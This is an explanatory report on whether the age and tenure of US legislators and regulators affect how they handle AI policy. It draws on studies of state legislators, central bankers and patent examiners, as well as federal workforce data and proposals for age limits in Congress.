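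The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On narrower questions, the parties agreed about academics, ranking them second on average for the ethical and social effects of AI and third for security and economic competitiveness.

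The parties differed more over legislation to increase government capacity and expertise in AI, which Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample, but because the response rate was low, the gap among all legislators may be a different size.

The researchers asked respondents their age and length of service, but the article reports no results by either. With 129 respondents spread over five age bands, a comparison by age could detect only very large differences.

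Two Colorado bills in the same study suggest that academic witnesses can soften party divisions. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill that restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, and it won some Republican votes. But the second bill also faced far less organised opposition, with only two witnesses against it, so the academics may not have made the difference.

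### Experts inside Congress

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own source of advice on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), an advocacy group, reports that OTA had nearly 150 scientists at its peak and produced about 750 reports, typically of 100 to 300 pages. Committee chairs requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. According to the American Physical Society, the subjects included President Reagan's plan for missile defence and options for addressing climate change.

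The Republican majority that took over the House in 1995 closed the OTA as part of its spending cuts. The OTA cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues that the closure left members without a good alternative to the industry's account of its products. Moran writes for a group that scrutinises corporate influence and calls the OTA a "resounding success", which is an opinion, not a measure of its effect on the laws Congress passed.

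Part of the OTA's work has moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. The U.S. Senate's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from July, would require the GAO to keep the team running.

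Members of Congress have tried for more than two decades to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment itself. Two leading advocates, Rush Holt and Bill Foster, are physicists. In a 2025 letter quoted in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, 34 representatives asked for $6 million to restore it. Zach Graves, who blamed poor preparation for the awkward hearings of 2018, thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year.

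Germany never closed its equivalent office, and its parliament published a study of generative AI only six months after the release of ChatGPT. But members of the Bundestag are also about ten years younger on average than members of the US House, so this example alone cannot show whether the office or the members' ages account for the quick response.

Fellowships bring technical knowledge into Congress on a smaller scale. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career conservative staff. Its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, says that aides come to him with no instructions except that "my boss wants to do something on AI". A fellow in the office can help turn such a request into a list of questions or a draft bill.

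Critics object that some fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships are useful on the whole but asks why Congress relies on outsiders to supply experts it could hire itself. Also, unless an office hires a fellow permanently, the fellow leaves and the office has to start again with the next one.

Congressional offices use specialist help when someone offers it. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a trial programme that matched ten congressional offices with researchers who study children and young people. The offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers or policy analysis, though offices that agree to join such a programme are probably more interested in research than most.

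Some legislators have scientific expertise themselves. According to Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024), earlier research found that state legislators with scientific or technical training often champion evidence-based policies, and that colleagues trust them on scientific questions. The researchers planned to send these legislators briefs on AI and track the bills they then sponsored, which would show whether the pattern holds for AI. Scientific training does not make anyone an expert on AI, but a chemist or an engineer may more easily understand a study of a model's performance and spot what it left out.

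### Can good advice make up for age?

Zelizer argues that modern policy is too complex for any one person, so it is wrong to blame individual legislators for badly informed laws. He thinks it is better to ask whether committees, staff and research offices work as they should. By this argument, a legislature with a strong technology office and a few trusted specialists should govern AI better than one without them, even if its members' average age is 65 and the other's is 45.

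Zelizer has some evidence that institutions matter. The legislature he studied abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation. In the two years before the change, the median member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans' bills. Afterwards the figure was 4.7 percent, with no similar fall for bills on other subjects. He thinks the committee had been supplying information that members needed. Members' ages could hardly have changed enough in two years to explain the drop, although other things may have changed at the same time. He also knew of no study that had compared a range of legislatures before and after they created research bureaus and similar bodies, so the general claim that these improve laws has had little direct testing.

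Critics can reply that advice helps only members who can judge it. Suppose a company's chief scientist tells a committee that its new model is safe, and a university researcher says that the company's tests were too easy. A technology office can explain why they disagree, but members still have to decide whom to believe and how much risk to accept. A member who has used AI, or has spent years questioning witnesses, may do this better than a colleague with the same briefing paper. The experiments provide little evidence about this skill because they mostly measured clicks, cosponsorships and votes, not how well legislators weighed conflicting advice. Zelizer's result on a flawed bill comes closest, but he did not break it down by age.

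Members must also want the advice. The OTA studied what committee heads asked it to study, so it could do little for a committee whose chair was not curious about a technology. If older chairs were less likely to ask, their age would still matter, even with a good advisory office. None of these studies tested that. Some older members clearly do want advice. DeLauro requested a primer on AI, and Foster, who was born in 1955, is still trying to revive the OTA.

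Party and money seem to be bigger obstacles. In the state survey, the parties were far apart on whether government needs more AI expertise. Kosar points out that Congress can fund its support agencies as it likes, but few politicians will argue for hiring more staff because voters often think Congress already has too many. Being young or new to office does not remove this reluctance. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker who led the push to close the OTA, was 52 at the time, and dozens of the Republicans in his majority were in their first term.

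## Does age or length of service shape how regulators decide?

Congress leaves much of the detail of technology policy to regulators, who employ specialists that Congress lacks. Unlike members of Congress, who can introduce a bill on any subject, regulators can use only the powers that a statute grants, and companies can challenge their decisions in court for exceeding those powers. The risk of losing such a case has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Regulators also do not face voters. The president appoints most agency heads, who often leave within a few years, while career staff may stay for decades under leaders of both parties. An agency can therefore have a young head and long-serving staff, or the reverse.

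No study found so far links regulators' age to how they oversee AI. Economists and legal scholars have studied central bankers and patent examiners, whose individual decisions are on record, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy. These decisions avoid some problems of roll-call votes because central bankers vote on the same question with the same data, and patent examiners each decide hundreds of similar cases.

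### Central bankers and the inflation they lived through

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate. Members known as hawks tend to want higher rates to hold down inflation, and doves want lower rates to support jobs. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, tested whether members' votes depend on the inflation they have lived through.

For each member at each meeting, they calculated the forecast of someone who had learned about inflation only from their own lifetime, with recent years counting more than distant ones. The model revises this forecast whenever inflation turns out higher or lower than expected. The size of the revision depends on age:

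strength of revision = 3.044 ÷ age in quarters of a year

Dividing 3.044 by the 160 quarters a 40-year-old has lived gives 0.019. For a 70-year-old, who has lived 280 quarters, it gives 0.011. The same surprise moves the younger person's estimates about 1.75 times as much, because they have less earlier experience to weigh against it. The 3.044 comes from an earlier study of ordinary consumers, so the researchers could not pick it to fit the central bankers' votes.

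They then examined 7,350 votes at 659 meetings between March 1951 and January 2014. Members dissented only 425 times, 265 of them hawkish and 160 dovish. The main analysis compared members at the same meeting, so the state of the economy can't explain the differences between their votes. It also controlled for age, sex, political party and whether the member ran a regional bank.

When a member's experience-based forecast was 0.1 percentage points higher, a typical difference between members, the chance of a hawkish dissent rose by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 4.0 percent. The chance of a dovish dissent fell by 0.8 points, from an average of 2.4 percent. Controlling for tenure did not change the results.

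Members' personal experience of inflation also affected their inflation predictions. Between 1992 and 2004, they gave that experience a weight of about 37 percent and the staff's forecast the other 63 percent. If the staff expected inflation of 2 percent and a member's experience pointed to 3 percent, the member would typically predict about 2.4 percent. Earlier research had found that departing from the staff forecast made the committee's predictions less accurate. Members with doctorates in economics relied on their experience about as much as the others did.

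Being young did not consistently make members hawks or doves. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the youngest members had the highest experience-based inflation forecasts, because they had lived with high inflation for a larger share of their lives. From the mid-1980s, they adjusted faster to low inflation, and their forecasts became the lowest.

This is close to a cohort effect, but it changes over a person's life. Malmendier and colleagues write that their model has "no fixed cohort effects". That helps them avoid the problem of separating the effects of age, birth year and current year, because experience-based forecasts are not linear in any of the three.

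The most extreme case is Henry Wallich, who was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through its hyperinflation as a child. As a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986, he dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the bank's history. His record fits the theory, but he may have had other reasons for his views.

Regulators have no comparable lifetime of experience with AI, since hardly anyone had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before late 2022. If they learn as central bankers do, younger regulators will change their minds about AI more than older ones after a surprising event, such as a serious accident. That would be an advantage if the accident revealed a lasting danger, but a drawback if it was a fluke.

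### Patent examiners become more lenient

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. They search for "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications that describe something similar. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and used staff directories to find out when each examiner had joined the office.

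The table compares examiners who worked in the same technical unit. The top row gives the results for the newest examiners, and each of the other rows shows the difference between them and a more experienced group.

| Examiner's years at the office | Applications granted | Patents granted without any rejection on the way | Earlier patents the examiner cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 66% | 10.5% | 6.6 |
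| 2–4 | +5.7 points | +6.0 points | −0.3 (not significant) |
| 5–7 | +11.0 points | +11.1 points | −1.0 |
| 8 or more | +11.2 points | +13.3 points | −1.7 |

Experienced examiners probably did not get easier cases. About two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors told the researchers that supervisors mostly assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. Experienced examiners were also more likely to grant patents at the first attempt, without any negotiation, which suggests that they were not just better at steering applicants towards a narrower claim that deserved a patent.

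Lemley and Sampat also looked at inventions submitted to the European Patent Office. When the European office had granted a patent, veteran and new American examiners were about equally likely to grant one too. Among the 869 applications it had rejected, American examiners with eight or more years of service were about 12 percentage points more likely than the newest ones to grant a patent. The veterans' extra patents therefore went mostly to doubtful inventions, although the researchers do not assume that the European office was always right.

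Lemley and Sampat suggest several reasons why examiners might become more lenient. Examiners must process applications faster as they rise in rank, and senior ones can approve patents without anyone checking their work. They may also lose touch with their technical field, which is what critics of older officials worry about. Lemley and Sampat could not tell these explanations apart. They measured tenure and had no information on examiners' ages, so an engineer who joined the office at 55 counts as a newcomer.

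### Time pressure explains much of the difference

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, separated workload from experience by following about 9,000 patent examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is supposed to spend on an application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. For applications on artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance fell from 45.1 hours at a junior grade (GS-7) to 23.4 hours at a senior one (GS-14).

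The same examiners granted patents 19 percentage points more often at the senior grade than at the junior one. The difference was still 11 points after the researchers accounted for years of experience.

Experience by itself had a different effect. The grant rate rose by about 8 points over the first few years, then declined until examiners with 14 or more years of service were no more likely to grant an application than newcomers. Grant rates also jumped when examiners reached the senior grade, then fell by about 2 points over their first five or six years in that grade. These declines suggest that long service does not make examiners lax.

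The study compares each examiner's decisions with that examiner's own earlier ones, so the results can't come from strict examiners quitting and lenient ones staying. Less supervision could explain some of the jump in grant rates at the highest grades, where examiners gain the right to approve applications alone. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which changed examiners' time allowance but not their supervision. The estimates of the effect of experience depend on an assumption, because Frakes and Wasserman had to group years of service into two-year blocks to separate them from changes over time.

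Patents that examiners granted after a promotion were also less likely to be renewed or cited later, which suggests that some were of lower quality. An AI regulator that doubled its senior staff's caseload might see a similar decline in scrutiny, which outsiders could mistake for indifference among experienced officials.

### The year an examiner joined

In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) used the same set of 1.4 million applications to ask whether examiners keep the habits they learn as recruits. Each cohort consists of examiners hired in the same year, whatever their age.

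Between 2002 and 2012, patent examiners hired in 1993 granted 84 percent of the applications they decided, and those hired in 2010 granted 45 percent. Much of this gap arose because the later recruits had less experience and worked only in years when the whole office was stricter. When experience, year of decision, pay grade and technical field were held constant, examiners hired in 1993 still granted patents about 11 percentage points more often than those hired in the late 2000s.

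The differences follow changes in how strict the office's managers were. They encouraged examiners to grant patents in the 1990s, became stricter during a quality campaign in 2003 and 2004, and relaxed again from 2010. Examiners hired in 2003 had a grant rate about 5 percentage points lower than those hired in 2002. Examiners hired in 1993 also became stricter during the 2000s, but they still granted patents more readily than new colleagues.

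Years of experience equal the current year minus the year of hire, just as age equals the current year minus the birth year. This makes it hard to tell which of the three explains a gradual trend, so the sudden drop in 2003 is better evidence.

A change in training provides further evidence. In 2006, when the office was strict, about half of its 1,218 new examiners received up to eight months of formal training, while the rest received the usual two weeks. Those with the longer training granted patents 2.3 percentage points less often in later years, as one would expect if they had absorbed more of the office's attitude. The office assigned recruits to training by technical field, not at random, so the researchers compared examiners within fields. In some versions of the analysis, the difference was only weakly significant.

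Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that the office may have hired different kinds of people in different years. They think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the changes do not match the ups and downs of the job market.

If AI regulators learn in the same way, officials who join when regulation is light may remain lenient after Congress tightens the law, and those who join after a scandal may remain strict. Their age when they joined would make no difference. Replacing older officials with younger ones would then matter less than what the agency taught its recruits.

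Officials who handle new technologies may also be newer to the job. Lemley and Sampat found that more than 60 percent of patent examiners in the computer field had less than a year's experience, compared with under 20 percent in mechanics and chemistry. They suggest that a boom in a new industry could slow patenting in that industry, because the patent office has to hire more examiners and new examiners reject more applications.

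A researcher could test this directly by comparing how patent examiners hired before and after the release of ChatGPT decide on AI patent applications. Adding each examiner's birth year would show whether age matters among those hired at the same time.

### The age of the federal workforce

The median federal employee was 47 in September 2026, and 13.6 percent of employees could already retire, according to *Demographics* (2026), an official statistics page from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Data from parts of the Department of War were incomplete that month.

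*The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026), an analysis of official data by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government, found that 7.9 percent of federal employees were under 30 in January 2026, compared with 19.4 percent of the whole US labour force. In September 2024, before President Trump returned to office, the federal share was 8.9 percent. The analysis is less reliable on older staff, because it describes the share aged 50 and over as falling during the same period but gives figures that rise from 35.7 percent to around 40 percent.

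Young people have been even rarer in technology jobs. In March 2018, only 3 percent of the government's 84,097 technology specialists were under 30, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *3 percent of government tech workers are under 30* (2018). That figure is too old to describe today's workforce, which has since gone through large cuts.

In 2025 the Trump administration reduced the federal workforce through firings, forced relocations and a programme that paid people to resign. It fired many employees still on probation, the trial period at the start of a federal job when agencies can dismiss people more easily. The workforce shrank by 12 percent between September 2024 and January 2026. Based on the percentages above, the number of employees under 30 fell by about 22 percent. Some of that drop came from people turning 30 while a hiring freeze kept agencies from replacing them.

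Agencies lost around 20,000 technology workers in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, said these workers included "a disproportionate number of young, tech-savvy federal employees".

Among the personnel agency's own staff, the cuts fell on both the youngest and the oldest. GAO (2026) found that 41 percent of the agency's employees under 30 left between December 2024 and March 2026. Of the under-30s who left, 60 percent were on probation, compared with 23 percent of everyone who left. Meanwhile, the number of employees aged 60 or over fell by 49 percent, so the agency lost much of its long experience as well as many of its newest recruits.

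Most employees on probation in early 2025 had joined after the release of ChatGPT. If the first year on the job shapes officials as much as it seems to at the patent office, the government lost many of those whose way of working had formed while generative AI was already in use. That loss has more to do with when they were hired than with how old they were.

The number of staff may matter more than their ages. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the workforce shrank by 18.0 percent at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and by 28.8 percent at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Pew Research Center. If the commission's workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have about 22 percent more work. The patent study suggests that officials with less time for each case examine it less carefully.

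The administration now wants to hire young people. In December 2025 it launched the U.S. Tech Force to recruit 1,000 engineers and other specialists, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. The government had already gutted two earlier technology programmes, 18F and the U.S. Digital Corps, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 the personnel agency set a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires should be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). By November, officials were complaining that too few young people applied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘We’re begging’*).

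Two-year jobs may bring in people who know current AI tools, but these recruits will leave after about two years, and patent examiners are still learning their work at that stage. The recruits' knowledge will be useful to a regulator only if permanent staff learn it from them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, would be a useful comparison because the government set it up only in 2023, so no employee, whatever their age, can have worked there for much more than three years. But it advises the government instead of regulating companies, and no figures on its employees' ages were available to compare with the American ones.

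### Why Lina Khan's record proves little

In June 2021, Lina Khan, then 32, became the youngest-ever chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Under her, the FTC challenged mergers by large technology companies, created an Office of Technology and, in January 2024, ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. Her supporters could cite this record as evidence that young regulators respond faster to new technology.

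But much else changed around the time Khan arrived. The White House had passed from Republicans to Democrats, and in July 2021 President Biden issued an order that urged agencies to promote competition more aggressively. Two months before Khan took over, the Supreme Court removed a legal tool the FTC had long used to recover money for consumers. ChatGPT appeared halfway through her term, so a chair of any age would probably have paid more attention to AI in 2024 than in 2021.

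Khan had also argued for tougher action against Amazon in a well-known article she wrote as a law student. Biden chose a critic of big technology companies who happened to be young. A 60-year-old with the same views might have done much the same. Jonathan Kanter, who was in his late forties when he took over the Justice Department's antitrust division, pursued similar policies in the same years.

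The FTC has also confronted a technology giant under an older chair. It filed its monopoly case against Facebook in December 2020 under Joseph Simons, a Republican in his early sixties.

Khan's results also depended on other commissioners and on judges. A chair has one vote among five commissioners, and for several months the commission was split evenly between the parties. Federal judges refused to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision and Meta's purchase of a virtual-reality company, and in 2024 a judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining rivals. Khan looks highly responsive if one counts the rules and cases she started, but less so if one counts only those that survived in court.

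Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who replaced Khan in January 2025, was also in his thirties. He kept the merger guidelines that she and Kanter had written, but his FTC stopped defending the non-compete ban, one of her most important policies. To isolate the effect of age, a researcher would need to compare many chairs from each party who took office at different ages under similar laws, and no single agency has had enough of them.

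## Would age limits or younger members speed up AI oversight?

A president can put a 32-year-old in charge of an agency, as Biden did with Khan, but voters choose members of Congress. Making a legislature younger means changing the rules about who may serve, or changing who runs and wins. Campaigners have proposed maximum ages, lower minimum ages and reserved seats for young people, though rarely with AI in mind. Nobody has tested how any of these changes affects technology law.

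### Maximum ages and the Constitution

The US Constitution sets minimum ages for members of Congress but no maximum. In June 2024, North Dakota voters adopted a maximum age for their own members of Congress by 60.84 percent to 39.16, according to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Congressional Age Limits Initiative (2024)*. The measure bars anyone who could turn 81 by the end of the year before their term finishes, according to Ballotpedia's *Article XVI, North Dakota Constitution*. Because Senate terms last six years and House terms last two, Senate candidates must be about 74 or younger on election day and House candidates about 78 or younger.

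If a court strikes down the age limit in North Dakota's measure, ballots must show how old any candidate over that limit will be at the end of the term (North Dakota Legislative Council, *2024 Primary Election Ballot Measure*, 2024). The measure also gives state courts 60 days at each level to rule on a case.

A court would probably strike down North Dakota's age limit for members of Congress. In *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton*, the 1995 case that ended Arkansas's term limits for Congress, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that states may not add to the qualifications in the Constitution. It reasoned that states never had that power because Congress did not exist before the Constitution created it. Mary Steurer, a reporter who covered the North Dakota vote, noted that the Court cited the case in March 2024 when it ruled that states could not keep Donald Trump off the ballot. State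 legislators expected that defending the age limit would cost about $1 million.

Some supporters may want a court challenge. Legal scholars told the Associated Press that they saw the measure as an attempt to reopen the 1995 ruling, as Dura reported in *North Dakota voters just approved an age limit for congressional candidates*. But anyone who sues has to show that the limit harms them, and none of the state's current members of Congress is old enough to be barred at their next election, so the limit could go untested for years.

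Verdict's *North Dakota's Measure 1 Asks "How Old is Too Old to Serve"* (2024), a legal commentary, argues that the limit would fail even if the Court abandoned the 1995 ruling. The Constitution already deals with the ages of members of Congress, so states may be unable to add age rules even if they can add others. The commentary also relies on the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which forbids denying adults the right to vote "on account of age". During the 1971 debates, one congressman said it would protect "not only an 18-year-old, but also the 88-year-old". The amendment mentions only voting, so this argument depends on reading the right to vote as including a right to stand for election. The commentary defends that reading with evidence from the debates over the Fifteenth Amendment, which banned racial discrimination in voting.

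An amendment to the US Constitution would avoid these problems. In September 2023 Representative John James, a Michigan Republican, proposed one that would bar anyone who would be 75 or older during their term as president, vice president or member of Congress. Nobody over 68 could win a full Senate term under this rule. The proposal went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to ProPublica's *H.J.RES.87* (2023), and LegiList's *HJRES 87* lists it as ended with that Congress. *It is time to consider age limits for our political leaders* (2026), an editorial in the Jesuit publication America Magazine, also supports a limit of 75.

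An amendment needs approval from two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Gramlich (2026), in *Most Americans favor big changes to the political system*, cites this hurdle as a big reason few such ideas are under active debate. Many of the members whose votes it needs would lose their seats under an age limit. Congress could exempt sitting members, as it exempted the sitting president when it proposed the two-term limit, but then its membership would stay old for longer. Either way, an age limit would be slow to improve oversight of a technology that changes every few months.

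States have more freedom over their own offices because the 1995 ruling concerned only Congress. A 2025 proposal in the Oregon Legislature would have asked voters to bar candidates aged 72 or older from the state legislature and statewide executive posts.

### Lower minimum ages and reserved seats

*Too Young to Run?* (McClean and Ono, 2024) reports that minimum ages for candidates typically range from 18 to 30 but reach 40 for some upper houses, including the Czech Senate. Lowering them is not always popular. In 2018, nearly two-thirds of Colorado voters rejected a proposal to cut the minimum for the state legislature from 25 to 21.

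Lowering the minimum age for Congress would change very little. House members can be as young as 25, but the youngest is 29. If people in their late twenties hardly ever win seats, few 22-year-olds would.

Some countries reserve parliamentary seats for young people. Uganda has five seats for youth representatives in a parliament of more than 500, and Rwanda has two in a lower house of 80. Morocco set aside 30 seats for people under 40 at its 2011 and 2016 elections, then dropped the rule. Tunisia's 2014 election law instead required parties to put a candidate aged 35 or under near the top of their lists in larger districts.

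Reserving a few seats for young people makes them visible but gives them few votes. Rules that reserve places for young candidates on party lists can do more, but they need districts that elect several members. Each U.S. House district elects only one, so parties there have no lists.

### What voters tell pollsters

In a late April 2026 poll, 80 percent of American adults supported a maximum age for congressional candidates, and 47 percent supported one strongly (Marist Poll, 2026). The pollsters first told respondents that Congress has a minimum age but no maximum. Support was 78 percent among Democrats and 83 percent among Republicans.

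Support for age caps was lower in Generation Z (72 percent) than in Generation X (83 percent). Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies generations, told NPR that people seem to agree an effective leader should not be 80 (Michigan Public, *In new poll, Americans voice broad bipartisan support for age caps*, 2026).

*Congress is getting older, and Americans aren't happy* (Dent and Merica, 2026) cites YouGov polls in which support for age limits rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 81 percent in 2023. The first poll asked about "elected officials" and the second about Congress, so part of the increase may come from the wording.

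Most supporters of age limits want a much lower limit than North Dakota's. Change Research's *Voters Back Age Limits for Government Officials* (2026), a July survey of 2,006 registered voters, found that 83 percent favoured a maximum age for Congress. Among those supporters, 30 percent chose 65, 31 percent chose 70, and only 12 percent chose 80 or older. A limit of 70 would remove about a quarter of the current Congress. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would still want the limit if it removed a representative they liked.

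### Why legislatures are old

Voters who want a maximum age keep electing people above it. James Curry told Roll Call that voters say they don't want older members but tend to elect them, especially incumbents. Perhaps voters secretly prefer older politicians or seldom have a good younger alternative.

McClean and Ono tested the first possibility in Japan, where adults under 45 made up 38.8 percent of the electorate between 2004 and 2019 but only 4.4 percent of mayors. They took photographs of two male models dressed like candidates and used an app to make each man look younger or older. Respondents guessed that the men in the three versions were about 37, 59 and 79.

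In March 2020, 2,901 voters saw photographs of two men and were asked which they would choose as mayor. Overall, voters liked the younger and middle-aged faces equally. They were more than 50 percentage points less likely to choose an older face than a younger or middle-aged one. Voters aged 65 and over disliked the older faces as much as everyone else did. Those under 45 preferred the younger face to the middle-aged one by 8.9 points.

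A separate group of 3,000 people rated one photograph at a time. They rated younger candidates 33.8 points lower than older ones on experience but 8.4 points higher on competence. They thought younger candidates were less likely to win than middle-aged ones, which may discourage parties and donors from backing them. They expected younger candidates to pay more attention to childcare, education and climate change, but technology was not among the 11 issues in the survey.

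A photograph gives voters very little information, and the penalty for age was far smaller in real elections. McClean and Ono compared almost everyone who ran for mayor from 2004 to 2019, allowing for incumbency, party and sex. Candidates aged 65 or over got about 5 points less of the vote than middle-aged ones, while those under 45 did as well as the middle-aged. The young people who run may be unusually talented, so this comparison doesn't rule out voter bias against them.

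The median candidate for mayor was 61 and the median winner was 62, so young people were missing from office mainly because they had not run.

An American experiment gave voters more information and found almost no effect of age. In 2020, researchers described a candidate for a state legislature to 1,000 people, keeping his profession, education and priorities the same but making him 23, 50 or 77. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated their likelihood of voting for him at 54.6, 55.0 and 52.0 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. But 47 percent called the 23-year-old inexperienced, compared with 23 percent for the 50-year-old, and a real opponent would exploit that doubt.

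The same researchers examined how people rated their own representatives in surveys from 2006 to 2020. After they allowed for party, ideology, seniority and effectiveness, the chance that a constituent approved was 60 percent for a representative aged 30 and 58 percent for one aged 80. The drop was larger among 18-year-old constituents, from 60 to 54 percent. Sharing the representative's party mattered far more, raising approval from 41 to 76 percent.

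These results point to barriers before election day. Running for office takes money, contacts and time away from work, and people tend to have more of these as they get older. McClean and Ono cite research in which young Americans say that politics puts them off. Members have a strong reason to stay in office because seniority brings power, and they start the next race with a known name and a list of donors.

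Voters can still overcome those advantages. In 2026, John Larson of Connecticut, 78, lost his primary to a 47-year-old challenger, and Adriano Espaillat of New York and Shri Thanedar of Michigan, both 71, lost theirs to Millennials. Helping younger people run would create more contests like these without a constitutional amendment.

### How much would a younger House change?

Suppose that members under 50 each introduce 1.5 AI bills in a Congress and older members 1.0. These numbers are invented, and so is the starting point, in which 30 percent of the House is under 50. The average is then

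0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 1.0 = 1.15 bills per member

If the younger share rises to 40 percent, the average becomes

0.40 × 1.5 + 0.60 × 1.0 = 1.20

Replacing about 44 older members with younger ones in a chamber of 435 would add about 22 AI bills, an increase of about 4 percent. The increase is small because a tenth of the seats change and younger members introduce, on average, 0.5 more AI bills each than older members. Even a House with no members over 50 would introduce only 30 percent more AI bills.

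An age limit would probably achieve less than the ten-point change because it doesn't require the replacements to be young. If a limit removed 10 percent of members and three in five of their successors were under 50, the younger share would reach 36 percent and the average would rise by less than 3 percent, to 1.18.

The calculation also assumes that youth causes the whole gap. If half of the gap exists because younger members are more often Democrats, and each replacement came from the departing member's party, the 4 percent would shrink to 2. Rouse and colleagues found no significant gap between Millennial and other state legislators even on Millennials' own priorities, so a gap of 50 percent on AI is a generous assumption.

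Members also influence one another. In Zelizer's experiments, every ten cosponsorships led to about eight more among officemates. If new AI bills spread the same way, the increase would be about 39 bills instead of 22, or nearly 8 percent. This is little more than a guess, because the figure comes from legislators signing other people's bills on veterans' affairs.

Control of a committee's agenda could matter much more than the number of bills introduced. If a committee receives 100 AI bills and marks up ten, a 4 percent increase in introductions would give it 104 bills and, at the same rate, still about ten markups. A new chair who cared about AI and doubled the rate would produce 20. But newcomers rarely become chairs, and an older chair could also double the rate.

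Age limits or younger members might not speed up oversight, even if they led to more AI bills. If party leaders allow time for only ten AI markups, a committee will hold ten whether it receives 100 bills or 140. Most AI bills in Congress already stall in committee, so a shortage of bills is not holding up oversight.

### Younger and older legislatures with AI laws

If younger legislatures acted sooner, they should have been the first to pass general AI laws, which cover many uses of AI instead of one problem such as deepfakes. The table uses average ages, which are easier to find than medians.

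| Legislature | Average age | First general AI law |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | about 50 (2019 and 2024 elections) | approved March 2024 |
| Colorado General Assembly | no comparable figure; all US state legislators averaged about 56 in 2015 | May 2024 |
| South Korea, National Assembly | about 56 (2024 election) | December 2024 |
| Japan, House of Representatives | 54.7 (2026 election) | May 2025 |
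| UK House of Commons | 48 (2024 election) | none by the end of 2025 |
| US House of Representatives | 57.9 (January 2025) | none |

Neither the youngest nor the oldest chamber in the table had a general AI law by the end of 2025, while South Korea's, whose members are on average eight years older than the youngest chamber's, passed one in 2024. Six hand-picked legislatures can't establish a pattern, and adding others could change the result.

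The legislatures also differ in who decides what they vote on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and both the European Parliament and national governments had to agree to it. British ministers control most of the Commons' timetable, and governments of both main parties chose to rely on existing regulators. In Colorado, a constitutional rule makes committees consider every bill on its merits, so a chair cannot block an AI bill by ignoring it, as a chair in Congress can. The lead sponsor of Colorado's AI bill was also the majority leader of the state senate.

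Passing a law early is also a poor measure of responsiveness. Japan's law mainly promotes AI and imposes no fines, while the EU's bans some uses. Colorado's legislature postponed its law in 2025 before it took effect. Britain has no general law, but its AI Security Institute is older than any of the laws in the table.

The American states would make a fairer comparison, since they share a constitution and a national economy. A researcher could record the median age of each legislature at every election since 2018 and see whether states whose legislatures became younger acted on AI sooner, allowing for changes in party control. States where many members retired at once would be the most useful.

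### The case for and against an age limit

Supporters' first argument for age limits is representation. Michael Hatch, an 18-year-old from Kansas, told NPR that a Congress of people in their seventies and eighties is "not representing people like me". Young people will live longest with AI's effects on work and education, so they have a claim to take part in decisions about it even if they would not make better ones. The Constitution already sets minimum ages for members of Congress, so supporters can fairly ask why it should not set maximum ages too.

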